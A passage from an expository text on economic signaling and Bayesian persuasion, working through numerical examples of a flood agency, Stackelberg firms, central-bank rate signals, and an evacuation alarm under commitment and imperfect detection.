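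3. The residents' expectation is correct only if D = β/2. Their estimate is then x − β/2, which is exactly t.

The separating equation gives the same answer. V_e is β and V_x is −2(x − t), which equals −β at x = t + β/2, so the slope of the strategy is 1, matching the slope of t + β/2.

If β is 0.4, the agency builds 20 centimetres too high, whatever its forecast. This adds β²/4, or 0.04, to its loss without misleading residents, who work out its estimate exactly. The agency and residents both remain uncertain about the flood itself, with a variance of 0.5.

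The agency can't do better by being honest once. If it built to its true estimate, it would avoid a loss of 0.04, but residents would still subtract 20 centimetres, which would reduce its payoff by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The exaggeration would benefit the agency only if residents assumed that the barrier matched its true estimate. The agency would then gain 0.08 and lose 0.04.

A normal distribution has no lowest value, so the usual boundary condition can't fix the starting point here. The equation has other solutions that cover every possible estimate, but in all of them the agency exaggerates by more than β/2 at every estimate, so the solution with a constant exaggeration of β/2 is the one in which it exaggerates least. If there were a lowest possible estimate, the agency would build honestly at that estimate and exaggerate more as the estimate rose. With β at 0.4, the exaggeration would reach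 10 centimetres when the estimate was 4 centimetres above the lowest, and 18 centimetres when it was 28 centimetres above.

Exaggerating by building the barrier too high is a milder problem than crying wolf, which destroys information. An agency with a higher estimate can always build a little higher than one with a lower estimate, so the exaggeration wastes money but leaves residents as well informed as the agency. If the barrier can't exceed two metres, however, some information is lost too, because agencies with the highest estimates all build to two metres and residents can't tell them apart.

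### When the two sides weigh the state differently

The agency's wish to worry residents is equally strong whatever the forecast. In a different kind of conflict, the two sides disagree about how strongly to react to the state. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) studies a sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be close to *a* times the state, while the receiver wants an accurate estimate. The sender sees the state exactly and commits in advance to a rule for its messages. Sending a message does not itself lower the sender's payoff.

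The sender reveals everything if a is above 1/2 and nothing if a is below 1/2. For example, an agency that thinks residents should react to only 40 percent of any departure from the average would rather reveal nothing, even though both sides agree on the direction of the reaction. The agency's ideal is closer to no reaction (a gap of 0.4 times the state) than to a full reaction (a gap of 0.6 times the state).

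A fixed bias, like wanting every estimate to be half a metre higher, makes no difference when the sender commits to a rule, because the receiver's estimate is right on average under any rule. The sender can affect only how much the estimate varies. The sender's expected loss is (1 − 2a) times the average squared estimate, plus a constant. The same algebra works for a sender with a noisy signal, with the sender's estimate in place of the state.

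Munif and colleagues then add noise between the sender and the receiver, and a penalty of ρ per unit of average squared message size. The sender now communicates only if a is above 1/2 and ρ is below (2a − 1) times the variance of the state divided by the variance of the noise. With a state variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.5 and a = 0.8, the sender stops communicating once ρ reaches 1.2.

If the state has several components, the sender may reveal some and hide others. In one example, the sender reveals a component with a weight of 0.8 and hides one with a weight of 0.2. If the two are correlated, the receiver still learns something about the hidden component from the message. Munif and colleagues leave open what would happen without commitment.

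### Why moving first can be a disadvantage

In Gal-Or's model of quantity leadership, the leader holds back its output to make its rival pessimistic about demand. Matsuno (2024) solves a version of this model in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage* and shows how large the effect is.

Two firms each make a product at no cost. Each firm's price is the level of demand, minus its own output, minus b times its rival's output, where b is between 0 (unrelated products) and 1 (identical ones). Only the leader has a signal about demand. The follower does best to subtract b times the leader's output from her estimate of demand and produce half the result.

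When b is 0.5, the leader in Matsuno's equilibrium produces 2/7 of its estimate of demand, so a follower who sees its output multiplies it by 3.5 to recover the estimate. One more unit from the leader leaves less room in the market, which lowers the follower's output by 0.25. It also makes her think demand is 3.5 higher, which raises her output by 1.75. On balance, she produces 1.5 more, so the leader has good reason to limit its output.

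The table compares outcomes when the leader's estimate of demand is 100.

| | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader moves first, both know its estimate | 42.9 | 39.3 | 1,607 | 1,543 |
| Both move at once, both know the estimate | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Leader moves first, only it knows its estimate | 28.6 | 42.9 | 1,429 | 1,837 |

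As in the barrier example, the follower isn't fooled. Private information lowers the leader's payoff by 178, and the leader would do better if both firms knew the estimate and moved at the same time.

In general, the leader produces (1 − b)/(2 − b²) times its estimate, and it earns less than the follower for any b between 0 and 1. This result depends on a modelling choice. Gal-Or took a strategy proportional to the estimate to be the only solution of the separating equation, but Matsuno points out that there are infinitely many. In the proportional solution, even the highest type distorts its output, because Matsuno lets the follower imagine levels of demand above the highest that can occur.

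Janssen and Maasland instead apply the boundary condition. Their products are identical and their leader knows demand exactly. If the highest possible demand is 100, a leader that sees 100 produces 50, as it would if the follower knew demand too. For lower levels, demand and the leader's output q satisfy

demand = 2q × [1 + ln(50/q)].

| Demand | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's output if the follower also knew demand |
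|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 91 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 74 | 18 | 28 | 37 |

When demand is 9 percent below its highest possible level, the leader produces 40 percent less than it would at that level. Janssen and Maasland show that the leader earns less than the follower exactly when demand is below 3/(2√e), or about 91 percent, of its highest possible level. Whether the leader earns less on average therefore depends on how often demand is near its maximum. In their simulations with all demand levels equally likely, the leader can earn less on average if the range of possible demand is wide enough.

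The disadvantage also depends on how much the follower needs the leader's information. In *One-Leader and Multiple-Follower Stackelberg Games with Private Information* (Nakamura, 2014), each firm gets its own noisy signal about demand for identical products. The leader has the advantage only if a follower's own signal is more than twice as precise as the leader's signal and the prior combined, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Otherwise, the follower relies so much on the leader's output that the follower produces more when the leader does.

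Several followers can drive the leader out of the market. With two followers, this happens once the leader's signal and the prior are together at least 1.5 times as precise as each follower's signal. All the followers see the leader's output and expand in response, so any positive output would be too costly for the leader.

*Stackelberg versus Cournot oligopoly with private information* (2021) extends the comparison to any number of firms that move one after another. The last firm expects to earn more than the first if there are at most four firms, or if their signals are uninformative enough relative to the prior. With private information, moving in sequence hurts consumers because total output is lower and prices are higher than when firms move at once. The reverse is true when all firms know demand.

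### When a leader hides its output

A leader could avoid this by keeping its output secret, but the follower would then wonder why. In Matsuno's model, the leader chooses an output and then either discloses it truthfully or conceals it, but can't prove what its signal was.

If the leader could prove what its signal was, it would always disclose it, because the follower would take silence as a sign of the highest demand. Politicians with secrets disclose them for the same reason when voters are fully rational. The leader doesn't always disclose its output, because doing so means holding output back to look pessimistic, which costs too much when its signal is high. Matsuno finds that the leader discloses its output when its signal is below some threshold and conceals it otherwise, so the follower infers from silence that demand is high, but not how high.

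Suppose the leader's signal is perfect and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. If b is 0.5, the threshold under Matsuno's condition is about 104. A follower who sees no output then estimates demand at 127, the average of the concealed levels, and produces 51.

| True demand | Leader's profit if it discloses | Leader's profit if it conceals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 357 | 151 | Disclose |
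| 104 | 1,548 | 1,548 | Either |
| 150 | 3,214 | 3,881 | Conceal |

The leader strongly wants the follower to know when demand is only 50, because she would otherwise produce too much, but is happy for her to think demand is 127, the average among leaders who conceal it, when it is really 150. Leaders who conceal demand above that average earn more than the follower, so secrecy partly restores the better-informed firm's advantage.

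The leader discloses less when the products are more similar, because the follower's reaction then matters more to it. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the threshold to 68, so the leader discloses 18 percent of the time instead of 54 percent. A more precise signal increases disclosure, because the follower draws a stronger conclusion from a well-informed leader's silence, which makes silence less attractive.

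The pattern changes if the leader's managers also care about the current share price. Investors can't see the signal either, so a leader that conceals its signal gets the same share price whatever the signal is, and managers may then disclose only when demand is moderate. The pattern also changes if the leader sometimes has no signal. The follower learns nothing about demand from an uninformed leader's output, so a leader with a signal close to the average may copy that output to seem uninformed.

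Matsuno's real examples include Toyota, which regularly publishes its planned vehicle production, and BMW, which forecast its deliveries of electrified vehicles in its 2021 annual report and stopped the following year. They show that firms can choose whether to disclose, but they don't test the prediction that leaders reveal bad news and hide good news, which would require knowing what the firms knew at the time.

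### What an interest rate reveals

A central bank's choice of interest rate is also an action that varies in strength. If the bank knows more about the economy than the public does, people may infer from a rate rise that the economy is stronger than they thought. They might then expect more growth and inflation, although higher borrowing costs normally reduce both.

Tang (2015), in *Uncertainty and the Signaling Channel of Monetary Policy*, adds this possibility to a standard model in which firms change their prices only from time to time. The bank knows the current strength of demand and its own output target, meaning how far above its normal level it currently wants output to be. The public learns both one period later. The bank raises the rate when demand is strong and lowers it when its target is high, so after a surprise rate rise, people can't tell whether demand is strong or the bank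 has lowered its target.

In the barrier example, residents know how much the agency gains from worrying them, so they can subtract the right amount. Here the bank's motives vary too, and one number can't reveal two unrelated facts. The public therefore remains uncertain even though Tang's bank observes both facts exactly. People divide a surprise between the two explanations according to how much each usually contributes. The share they attribute to demand is

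f_d²σ_d² ÷ (f_d²σ_d² + f_y²σ_y²),

where f_d and f_y are the strength of the rate's response to demand and to the target, and σ_d² and σ_y² are the variances of unexpected changes in each. If the bank responds equally strongly to both, but demand is four times as variable, people attribute 80 percent of any surprise to demand.

Tang shows that a surprise rise can raise forecasts of inflation and output, but only if people are much more uncertain about demand than about the target and the bank offsets changes in demand only partly. If the bank offset them completely, news of strong demand would have no effect on forecasts, because people would know the bank would cancel it out. Forecasts would then respond only to the part of the surprise that people attribute to the target, and a rise would lower them.

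A bank that understands this has a reason to distort its rate, as the river agency distorts its barrier. If it cuts the rate, people suspect a high output target and expect more inflation. This makes a cut less attractive, so inflation is more stable than it would be if people could see the target. If the hidden fact is instead the markup firms charge over their costs, a cut suggests that markups are low, which reduces expected inflation. The bank then cuts too readily, and inflation becomes less stable. Tang uses this contrast to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether central banks should be open about what they know.

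*Signalling Effects of Monetary Policy* (Melosi, 2017) studies firms that each have their own incomplete information and also learn from the policy rate. When the central bank raises the rate to reduce inflation, firms can infer that it sees inflationary pressure, which weakens the effect of the rise. Tang reports that adding this channel helped the model fit American data in an early version of Melosi's paper.

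### Do people learn about the economy from interest rates?

Tang describes a case from February 2010, when the US Federal Reserve raised the rate it charges banks for emergency loans. The Fed stated in its press release that the change did not signal any change in the economic outlook. The *Financial Times* nevertheless ran an article headed "Fed Discount Rate Rise Sends Recovery Signal".

Romer and Romer (2000) found that the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts were better than some private ones, so the bank may well have had information that private forecasters lacked. They and later researchers also found that private forecasts of inflation or output tend to rise slightly after the bank raises rates, although higher rates would normally be expected to lower them.

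Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2018), in *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, made the best-known case for such an information effect. They measured how far market interest rates moved in the 30 minutes around each scheduled Federal Reserve announcement, a window so short that the announcement is probably the only important news. After a surprise rise in rates, professional forecasters raised their forecasts of output growth, which is hard to explain if a rise only makes borrowing more expensive.

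Tang's own test uses a prediction specific to her model, that people should learn more from the rate when they are more uncertain. She measures rate surprises from the prices of interest-rate futures and compares them with changes in professional forecasts of inflation. On average, a surprise rise in the rate raises these forecasts slightly, and it raises them more when forecasters were very uncertain about their previous forecast. One rival theory is that higher rates raise inflation by increasing firms' borrowing costs, but there is no obvious reason why that effect should depend on forecasters' uncertainty.

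Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, offer a more serious rival explanation. Suppose a strong employment report comes out after forecasters have submitted their monthly forecasts but before the Federal Reserve meets. The Fed raises rates by more than markets expected, and the forecasters raise their forecasts the following month. The two changes occur together only because the Fed and the forecasters both responded to the same report. The 30-minute window isolates the movement in interest rates, but the change in forecasts still covers a whole month, so the problem remains.

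Bauer and Swanson found that the puzzling response largely disappears once the analysis includes public news released before the announcement. They also asked forecasters how they respond to the bank's decisions, and examined how share prices react to those decisions. They concluded that there is little if any information effect. Tang's finding about uncertainty doesn't clearly count against this conclusion, since forecasters who are unsure of their last forecast probably also react more strongly to public news.

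Bauer and Swanson's explanation still requires investors to make a mistake, because a rate rise that follows public news shouldn't otherwise surprise them. They suggest that investors underestimated how strongly the Federal Reserve responds to such news. In the signalling game, this corresponds to a follower who has the authority's information but is wrong about its strategy, an error that perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out by assumption.

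## What the authority would gain by committing to a rule in advance

In every version of the evacuation game so far, the officer looks at the panel and then does whatever seems best. Suppose instead that the building's owner decides in advance how often the alarm will sound after each reading, wires the panel to follow that rule, and tells the occupants what the rule is. The rule may involve chance, such as sounding the alarm with probability one in five after an all-clear reading.

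### Kamenica and Gentzkow's method

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best rule by searching through the beliefs that rules can produce, which is easier than searching through the rules themselves. A rule splits the follower's prior into several possible beliefs, each with its own probability, and the average of these beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of beliefs that meets this condition Bayes plausible. They prove that this is the only restriction, so a sender who can observe the state can produce any Bayes-plausible set of beliefs by choosing the right rule.

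The simplest illustration is an authority with a perfect detector that wants as many obeyed orders as possible and cares about nothing else.

1. Find the follower's response to each belief. The occupant leaves if she puts the probability of a threat at 0.2 or more.
2. Draw the authority's payoff as a function of that belief. The graph is a single step, at 0 for beliefs below 0.2 and at 1 from there on.
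3. Pick two points on the graph, one on each side of the prior, and join them with a straight line. A rule that produces those two beliefs gives the authority an average payoff equal to the line's height at the prior.
4. Choose the highest such line. Here it runs from belief 0, where the payoff is 0, to belief 0.2, where it is 1. At the prior of 0.1 its height is 0.5.
5. Turn the beliefs back into a rule. The probability of an order in a given state is the belief in that state after an order, times the total probability of an order, divided by the state's prior probability. This gives 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 1 when there is a threat and 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.444 when there isn't.

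The authority can therefore get occupants to leave on half of all occasions, although there is a threat on only a tenth of them. Repeating step 4 for every possible prior, a procedure economists call concavification, produces a new curve called the concave closure. The authority gains from a rule wherever this curve is above the original graph. At a prior of 0.25 the two coincide and the authority gains nothing, because occupants would obey even an uninformative order.

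Under the best rule, an occupant who hears nothing is certain there is no threat, and one who hears an order is indifferent between leaving and staying. If she strictly preferred to leave, the authority could issue a few more unsupported orders and she would still obey.

### What a noisy signal rules out

The officer can't make silence prove that there is no fire, because she doesn't know whether there is one. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by redefining the state as the most informative observation the sender can get. For the officer that is the panel reading, which shows a threat with probability 0.26. An occupant's belief that there is a fire reaches 0.2 when she assigns probability 0.616 to the panel having shown a threat. The highest line now runs from 0 to 0.616, and its height at 0.26 is 0.26 ÷ 0.616, or 0.422.

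The same figure comes from working with beliefs about the fire. The occupant's belief can't go outside the range of the officer's own, which is 0.027 to 0.308. If it is 0.2 after an order, and as low as possible after silence, the share of occasions with an order must be

(π − γ_n) ÷ (k_F − γ_n) = (0.1 − 0.027) ÷ (0.2 − 0.027) = 0.422.

So obeyed orders can come at most 42.2 percent of the time with this detector, against 50 percent with a perfect one.

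With only two readings, the follower's beliefs need only stay within the range of the officer's beliefs and average to the prior. With more readings, there are further requirements. Suppose a detector leaves the officer with a belief of 0 a tenth of the time, 0.2 another tenth, and 0.1 the rest. No rule could give the follower beliefs of 0 and 0.2 half the time each, even though they stay within the range and average to 0.1, because the officer herself reaches 0.2 only a tenth of the time. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, characterise the average estimates that a rule can produce, using a theorem by David Blackwell for comparing how informative experiments are.

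### The example under commitment

The officer in the example also cares about what orders cost. Even so, an obeyed order is worth giving after an all-clear, so she wants as many unsupported orders as the occupant will put up with. The limit is 21.9 percent of all-clears, exactly as in the cry-wolf equilibrium. (With a perfect detector she would want none, since an evacuation without a fire only costs her 0.02. The 50 percent limit would be of no use to her.)

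| Per 1,000 occasions | Cry-wolf equilibrium | Binding sincere rule | Best binding rule for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 422 | 260 | 422 |
| Compliance rate | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Threats that harm the occupant | 50.4 | 20 | 15.6 |
| Officer's loss | 57.1 | 25.2 | 24.1 |
| Occupant's loss | 100 | 72 | 100 |

Commitment cuts the officer's loss from 0.057 to 0.024 per occasion, although she gives orders after the same readings and just as often. The occupant's belief after an order is also the same, 0.2, and only the occupant's response differs. In the cry-wolf equilibrium, the officer would sound the alarm after every all-clear if occupants didn't disobey some orders. Under commitment, the wiring prevents her from doing so, and occupants can obey every order. She would still like to break the rule. On 578 of the 1,000 occasions, the panel shows an all-clear and the rule requires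 silence, and each time an obeyed order would make her better off by 0.007.

The occupant gains nothing from the officer's best rule. If the officer instead followed a sincere rule, giving orders only after threat signals, the occupant's loss would fall to 0.072 and the officer's would be only 0.001 higher than under the best rule. An owner who gave the occupant's losses even a twentieth of the weight of the officer's would choose the sincere rule.

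Commitment improves on the equilibrium with orders only in the cry-wolf case, because that is the only case in which the officer's later choices would undermine what she wants. Commitment also prevents the officer from getting stuck in the silent equilibrium because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, the announced rule fixes what each message means.

### The part that tie-breaking plays

The figure of 100 percent compliance assumes that an occupant with a belief of exactly 0.2, who is indifferent, will comply. Kamenica and Gentzkow likewise assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) gives the usual justification, that the sender could make the receiver strictly prefer that action by changing the rule very slightly.

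In the example, the owner could set the alarm to sound after 21 percent of all-clears instead of 21.9 percent. The occupant's belief after an order would then be 0.203, so she would strictly prefer to leave. The officer's loss would rise by only 0.00005. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show more generally that the sender's equilibrium payoff in persuasion games is typically unique, so tie-breaking seldom matters.

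This remedy requires commitment, because an uncommitted officer would be tempted to give many more unsupported orders if occupants always complied. The modeller therefore can't freely choose what the indifferent occupant does in the cry-wolf equilibrium.

### When an order costs nothing

At the other extreme, the officer can't commit and giving an order is free. She still loses 0.01 if the occupant leaves. Her gain from an order is then r(γ − 0.01), which is positive after either signal as long as anyone obeys. She would therefore always give an order, the occupant's belief would stay at 0.1, and the occupant would stay at her desk. So in every equilibrium the occupant ignores every order, and both players lose 0.1. (The officer may still give orders in some pattern, since they cost her nothing, but the pattern can't be informative enough to make anyone leave.)

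This is cheap talk, and the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example does just as badly under it. Kamenica and Lin (2024) note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that without commitment, the judge would ignore the prosecutor and always acquit.

The evacuation game lies between cheap talk and persuasion. If the officer can't commit to a rule, her loss is 0.1 when orders carry no penalty for her and 0.057 when each carries a penalty of 0.01. If she can commit, her loss with the same penalty is 0.024. The penalty provides part of the benefit of commitment. It makes an order after an all-clear unattractive unless enough people obey, so occupants can limit such orders by disobeying some of the time. Without the penalty, only total disobedience would discourage such orders.

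Kamenica and Lin also show that in a cheap-talk setting with finitely many states and actions, apart from exceptional cases, commitment is valuable if and only if a committed sender would want to randomise. When a rule without randomising is best, the sender would follow it without being bound to it. If she preferred the response to a different message in some state, she could improve the rule by occasionally sending that message there, rarely enough that the receiver's responses wouldn't change.

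With free orders, the officer's best rule involves randomising after an all-clear, so the test correctly indicates that commitment is valuable, though not how valuable. Randomising saves a committed officer only 0.003 compared with a sincere rule, while commitment saves her 0.080. Kamenica and Lin show that the two values can be arbitrarily far apart in either direction. They also calculate that if the receiver has two actions and there are many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences.

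### When the action also affects payoffs

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a message only informs, whereas an alarm also lowers payoffs directly. In *Signaling with Commitment*, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025) study senders who commit to a rule for choosing actions like alarms, and find that concavification can give the wrong answer.

In the paper's main example, an organisation receives a grievance that is either valid or invalid, and can dismiss it or provide a remedy. Outside stakeholders, such as donors, see only what the organisation did, and retaliate if they think it probably handled the case badly. Suppose that dismissal is worth 1 to the organisation and a remedy 0, that retaliation lowers its payoff by 0.6, and that stakeholders retaliate against a dismissal if they put the probability that the grievance was invalid below 0.8. Before they see the organisation's action, they put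 that probability at 0.6. If the organisation can't commit to a rule in advance, it dismisses every grievance, stakeholders retaliate, and its payoff is 0.4.

To find the best rule, picture a graph with the stakeholders' belief that the grievance is invalid along the bottom. It needs two lines, because the payoff depends on the action as well as on the belief:

- The dismissal line is flat at 0.4 until the belief reaches 0.8, where it jumps to 1.
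- The remedy line is lower throughout. It starts at 0 and drops to −0.6 at higher beliefs, where stakeholders think the remedy was undeserved.

Stakeholders see only the action, so each action produces a single belief, and a rule can use at most one point from each line. Concavification would give a height of 0.85 at the prior by joining two points on the dismissal line, at beliefs 0 and 0.8. The organisation can't achieve this, because stakeholders would have to hold different beliefs after different dismissals.

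The points that can be reached in this way form the topological join of the two lines, which consists of the lines themselves and every straight segment from a point on one to a point on the other. The best segment here runs from the remedy line at belief 0 to the dismissal line at belief 0.8, and its height at the prior is 0.75. The organisation therefore commits to remedying 62.5 percent of valid grievances, so that its dismissals are credible enough to prevent retaliation.

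If the organisation could also publish information about individual cases, it would get 0.85 by dismissing all of them and admitting that some were valid. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr see this as an argument for confidentiality rules, because the organisation provides remedies only when it has no other way to inform stakeholders.

The officer's graph also has two lines. Silence gives her −α. An order gives her −α − 0.01 when the belief is below 0.2 and −0.02 when it is 0.2 or higher. The segment that is highest at the prior joins silence at 0.027 to an order at 0.2. It uses one point from each line, so concavification happens to give the right answer. This also means that a committed officer would gain nothing by adding announcements to the alarm.

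Boleslavsky and Shadmehr then separate commitment to actions from commitment to information. They use a well-known game in which a sender, who is tough or timid, has beer or quiche for breakfast, and a receiver decides whether to fight. The tough type gets a payoff of 1 from beer, and the timid type gets 1 from quiche. Suppose a fight lowers the timid type's payoff by 2 and doesn't affect the tough type's. Suppose also that the receiver fights if the probability that the sender is tough is below 0.4, and that the prior probability is 0.35.

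| What the sender can commit to | Sender's best average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.30 |
| Information only | 0.225 |
| Actions only | 0.275 |
| Both | 0.40 |

Oddly, a sender who can commit only to actions always has quiche when tough, and sometimes has beer and gets into a fight when timid. This makes quiche safe, and since most timid senders choose it too, the sender does better on average.

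For the officer, it would be enough to commit to a rule for disclosing information, without committing to a rule for the alarm. Suppose a display in the lobby automatically shows "caution" after every threat signal and after 21.9 percent of all-clears, and "clear" otherwise, while she remains free to sound the alarm whenever she likes. After "caution", she gives an order whatever the panel shows, and occupants obey because their belief is already 0.2. After "clear", they would ignore an order, so she doesn't give one. Her loss is 0.024, the same as if the owner had wired the alarm itself.

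### Authorities that already know something

An officer who chooses a rule for the alarm after looking at the panel has not committed to anything, because she will pick the rule that suits the reading. She might still commit to a further public test, such as sending someone to look for smoke and broadcasting what they find. Occupants could then learn from her choice of test as well as from its result.

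*Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) studies a sender who receives a noisy private signal, then chooses a public experiment to convince the receiver that the state is good. In earlier work by Hedlund (2017), which Jiang summarises, experiments are free, and more optimistic senders are keener on informative ones, much as Spence's more productive workers are keener on education. In the equilibria that pass the D1 criterion, either the sender's choice of experiment reveals her private signal or every type chooses an experiment that reveals the state, so the receiver should welcome a sender with private information.

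Jiang shows that this conclusion can fail when experiments are costly and good and bad results cost different amounts. In a drug trial, bad news costs more, because the company has to treat patients who don't recover with existing drugs. In a start-up, good news may cost more if engineers get a bonus for each feature that works. If good news isn't much more costly than bad, only one equilibrium passes D1, and it is separating. Every sender except the most pessimistic runs a more informative experiment than they would if the receiver knew their signal, to stop less optimistic senders from imitating them.

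If good news is much more costly than bad news, optimistic senders expect an informative experiment to cost more, because they expect more good news. Single crossing then fails, and different types of sender may choose the same experiment. In some of these equilibria, the receiver learns less than she would from a sender with no private information. This may explain why investors pay for outside experts even when entrepreneurs know more.

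### Can the authority really commit?

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of commitment with examples. US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered in advance. For an alarm, the equivalent is automatic wiring that the officer can't override. Most authorities keep some discretion, so it matters how much of the gain remains when commitment is weaker.

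Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, suppose that the receiver can see how often each message is sent but can't check how the sender chooses it. The sender can therefore depart from the rule undetected only if those frequencies stay the same. In one of their examples, 30 percent of a dealer's cars are good, and buyers want a car if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The dealer would like to commit to passing all the good cars and three sevenths of the bad ones, or 60 percent of all his cars. But an unsold good car is worth more to him than an unsold bad one, so he would secretly fail the good cars and pass the same number of additional bad ones. Buyers expect this, so no informative rule is credible.

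By contrast, a school that grades students prefers to place good ones, so it does not want to swap them for weak ones, and its best rule is credible. Lin and Liu prove that the sender's best rule is credible whenever the receiver has two actions and both sides gain more from the higher action in higher states.

The officer's case resembles the school's. If the number of alarms has to stay at 422 per 1,000 occasions, she can add an unsupported order only by dropping one that follows a threat signal, which would raise her expected loss by 0.281. A public count of alarms could therefore replace the wiring, even if nobody else ever sees the panel. However, the count is reliable only over many occasions. Over 100 occasions, an officer who followed the rule perfectly could easily give anywhere from 32 to 52 orders.

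**Rules that bind only some of the time.** Min (2021) and Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) pioneered models in which the sender can escape the rule with some probability. Suppose the wiring works with probability ρ and otherwise leaves the decision to the officer, and occupants can't tell whether it worked. If occupants always obey, an officer who is free to choose gives an order after every all-clear. Occupants will still obey as long as orders follow no more than 21.9 percent of all-clears overall, so ρ must be at least 0.781.

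When ρ is above 0.781, the officer loses nothing from imperfect commitment. At 0.9, for example, the owner sets the wiring to sound the alarm after only 13.2 percent of all-clears, which leaves room for the officer's own orders, and the officer's loss is still 0.024. Just below 0.781, compliance can't exceed 58.7 percent and her loss jumps to 0.057. In this example, commitment can therefore be far from perfect and keep its full value, but it loses all of that value once ρ falls slightly below the threshold.

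An authority might instead commit to payments. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies players who commit to making transfers or burning money, without promising to disclose anything. An officer who had to pay a fee for each alarm would have less reason to sound one after an all-clear. But when both sides make such commitments at the same time, some equilibria can be worse than every equilibrium of the original game.

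Even a sender who honestly reports one test may secretly run others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) gives an example in which the receiver has three possible responses, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The receiver chooses the response worth 2 if the probability of a good state is between 1/3 and 2/3. Once the receiver's belief is in that range, the sender can run a second test that reveals the state, and publish the result only if it is good. Receivers who suspect this will treat silence as evidence of a bad state.

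If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender can't get the full commitment payoff in any equilibrium. Knowing the maximum number removes this obstacle, because the sender can run that many uninformative tests and publish them all to prove that nothing is hidden. Once an occupant has obeyed an alarm, the officer has no reason to run more tests, since no further evidence could make her response any better for the officer. An alarm system with a middle level, such as "stand by", could give the officer a reason to do so.

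*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about a sender who can withhold results. It finds that the sender gets the full commitment payoff in some equilibrium if the sender can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a suitable punishment. The punishment must be an action that the sender never prefers, in any state, to those the receiver would take under the best rule. But this is the sender's best equilibrium, and the players might end up in another.

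New occupants may not know the rule and may have to learn from past alarms. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) models a rule that binds only some of the time and a trusted certifier that publishes past recommendations together with what turned out to be true. Receivers don't need to know which recommendations came from the rule and which from the sender's discretion, so an occupant would only need to learn how often past alarms coincided with a fire. Zhang and Li prove that with enough records the receiver will very probably follow the recommendations, provided that doing so is better for her by some margin. The officer's best rule leaves no margin, so this result doesn't cover it. The model also assumes that the sender can't influence the certifier, so receivers have to trust the certifier instead of the sender.

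*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies receivers who estimate the rule from experience and act on the estimate. Rules that would be best if the receiver knew them do badly here, because they leave her indifferent between actions, so a small error in her estimate changes her decision.

The effect is large in the evacuation example. Suppose an occupant knows what happened on the last 20 alarms and obeys the next one only if at least a fifth of them were real. Under the officer's best rule, exactly a fifth of alarms are real on average, so fewer than a fifth of the last 20 will be real 41 percent of the time by chance, and she will ignore the next alarm. The officer's average loss is then 0.057, no better than without commitment. Under the sincere rule, 31 percent of alarms are real on average, she ignores the alarm 9 percent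 of the time, and the officer's average loss is 0.033.

Probine and colleagues reach a similar result by computer for a planner who sends safety alerts to visitors to a city. The planner wants to keep visitors well away from an incident, while they want to get as close to the centre as they safely can. When visitors have to learn the rule over 100 rounds, the better rule relies on two different alerts instead of four and gives them a clearer reason to choose one place over the next best.

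## Changing the accuracy of signals, the cost of acting and what the follower sees

An owner who can't bind the officer to a rule can still change the conditions under which she decides by buying a better detector, raising or lowering her cost of giving an order, or letting other people see more or less of what she sees and does. This section starts from the example's cry-wolf equilibrium, in which the officer loses 0.057 per occasion and the occupant loses 0.1. The figures assume that the players reach an equilibrium with orders whenever one exists.

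### A more accurate detector

The prior odds of a threat are 1 to 9, and a threat signal multiplies them by τ/(1 − τ). A sincere order persuades the occupant only if the resulting odds are at least 1 to 4 (a probability of 0.2), which requires an accuracy τ of at least 0.692. At a second threshold, an accuracy of 0.845, the officer starts to trust an all-clear, and sincere orders replace the cry-wolf equilibrium.

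| Accuracy τ | All-clears followed by an order | Compliance rate | Officer's loss per 1,000 occasions | Occupant's loss per 1,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | No orders | – | 100 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 2% | 28% | 84.6 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 13% | 39% | 75.0 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 22% | 59% | 57.1 | 100 |
| 0.84 | 28% | 93% | 26.1 | 100 |
| 0.85 | 0% | 100% | 19.4 | 59 |
| 0.90 | 0% | 100% | 13.6 | 46 |

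Between the two thresholds, a more accurate detector leads the officer to give orders after an all-clear more often. A threat signal becomes more convincing, so she can give more of these unsupported orders before the occupant's belief falls to 0.2. Even so, compliance rises, because the officer trusts an all-clear more than before and an order after one is worth giving only if the occupant is more likely to obey.

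The occupant's loss stays at 0.1 until accuracy passes 0.845, then drops at once to 0.060. The officer's loss is 0.020 just below and just above that threshold. An owner who counts only the officer's losses could therefore stop improving accuracy just before the gain that matters most to the occupant.

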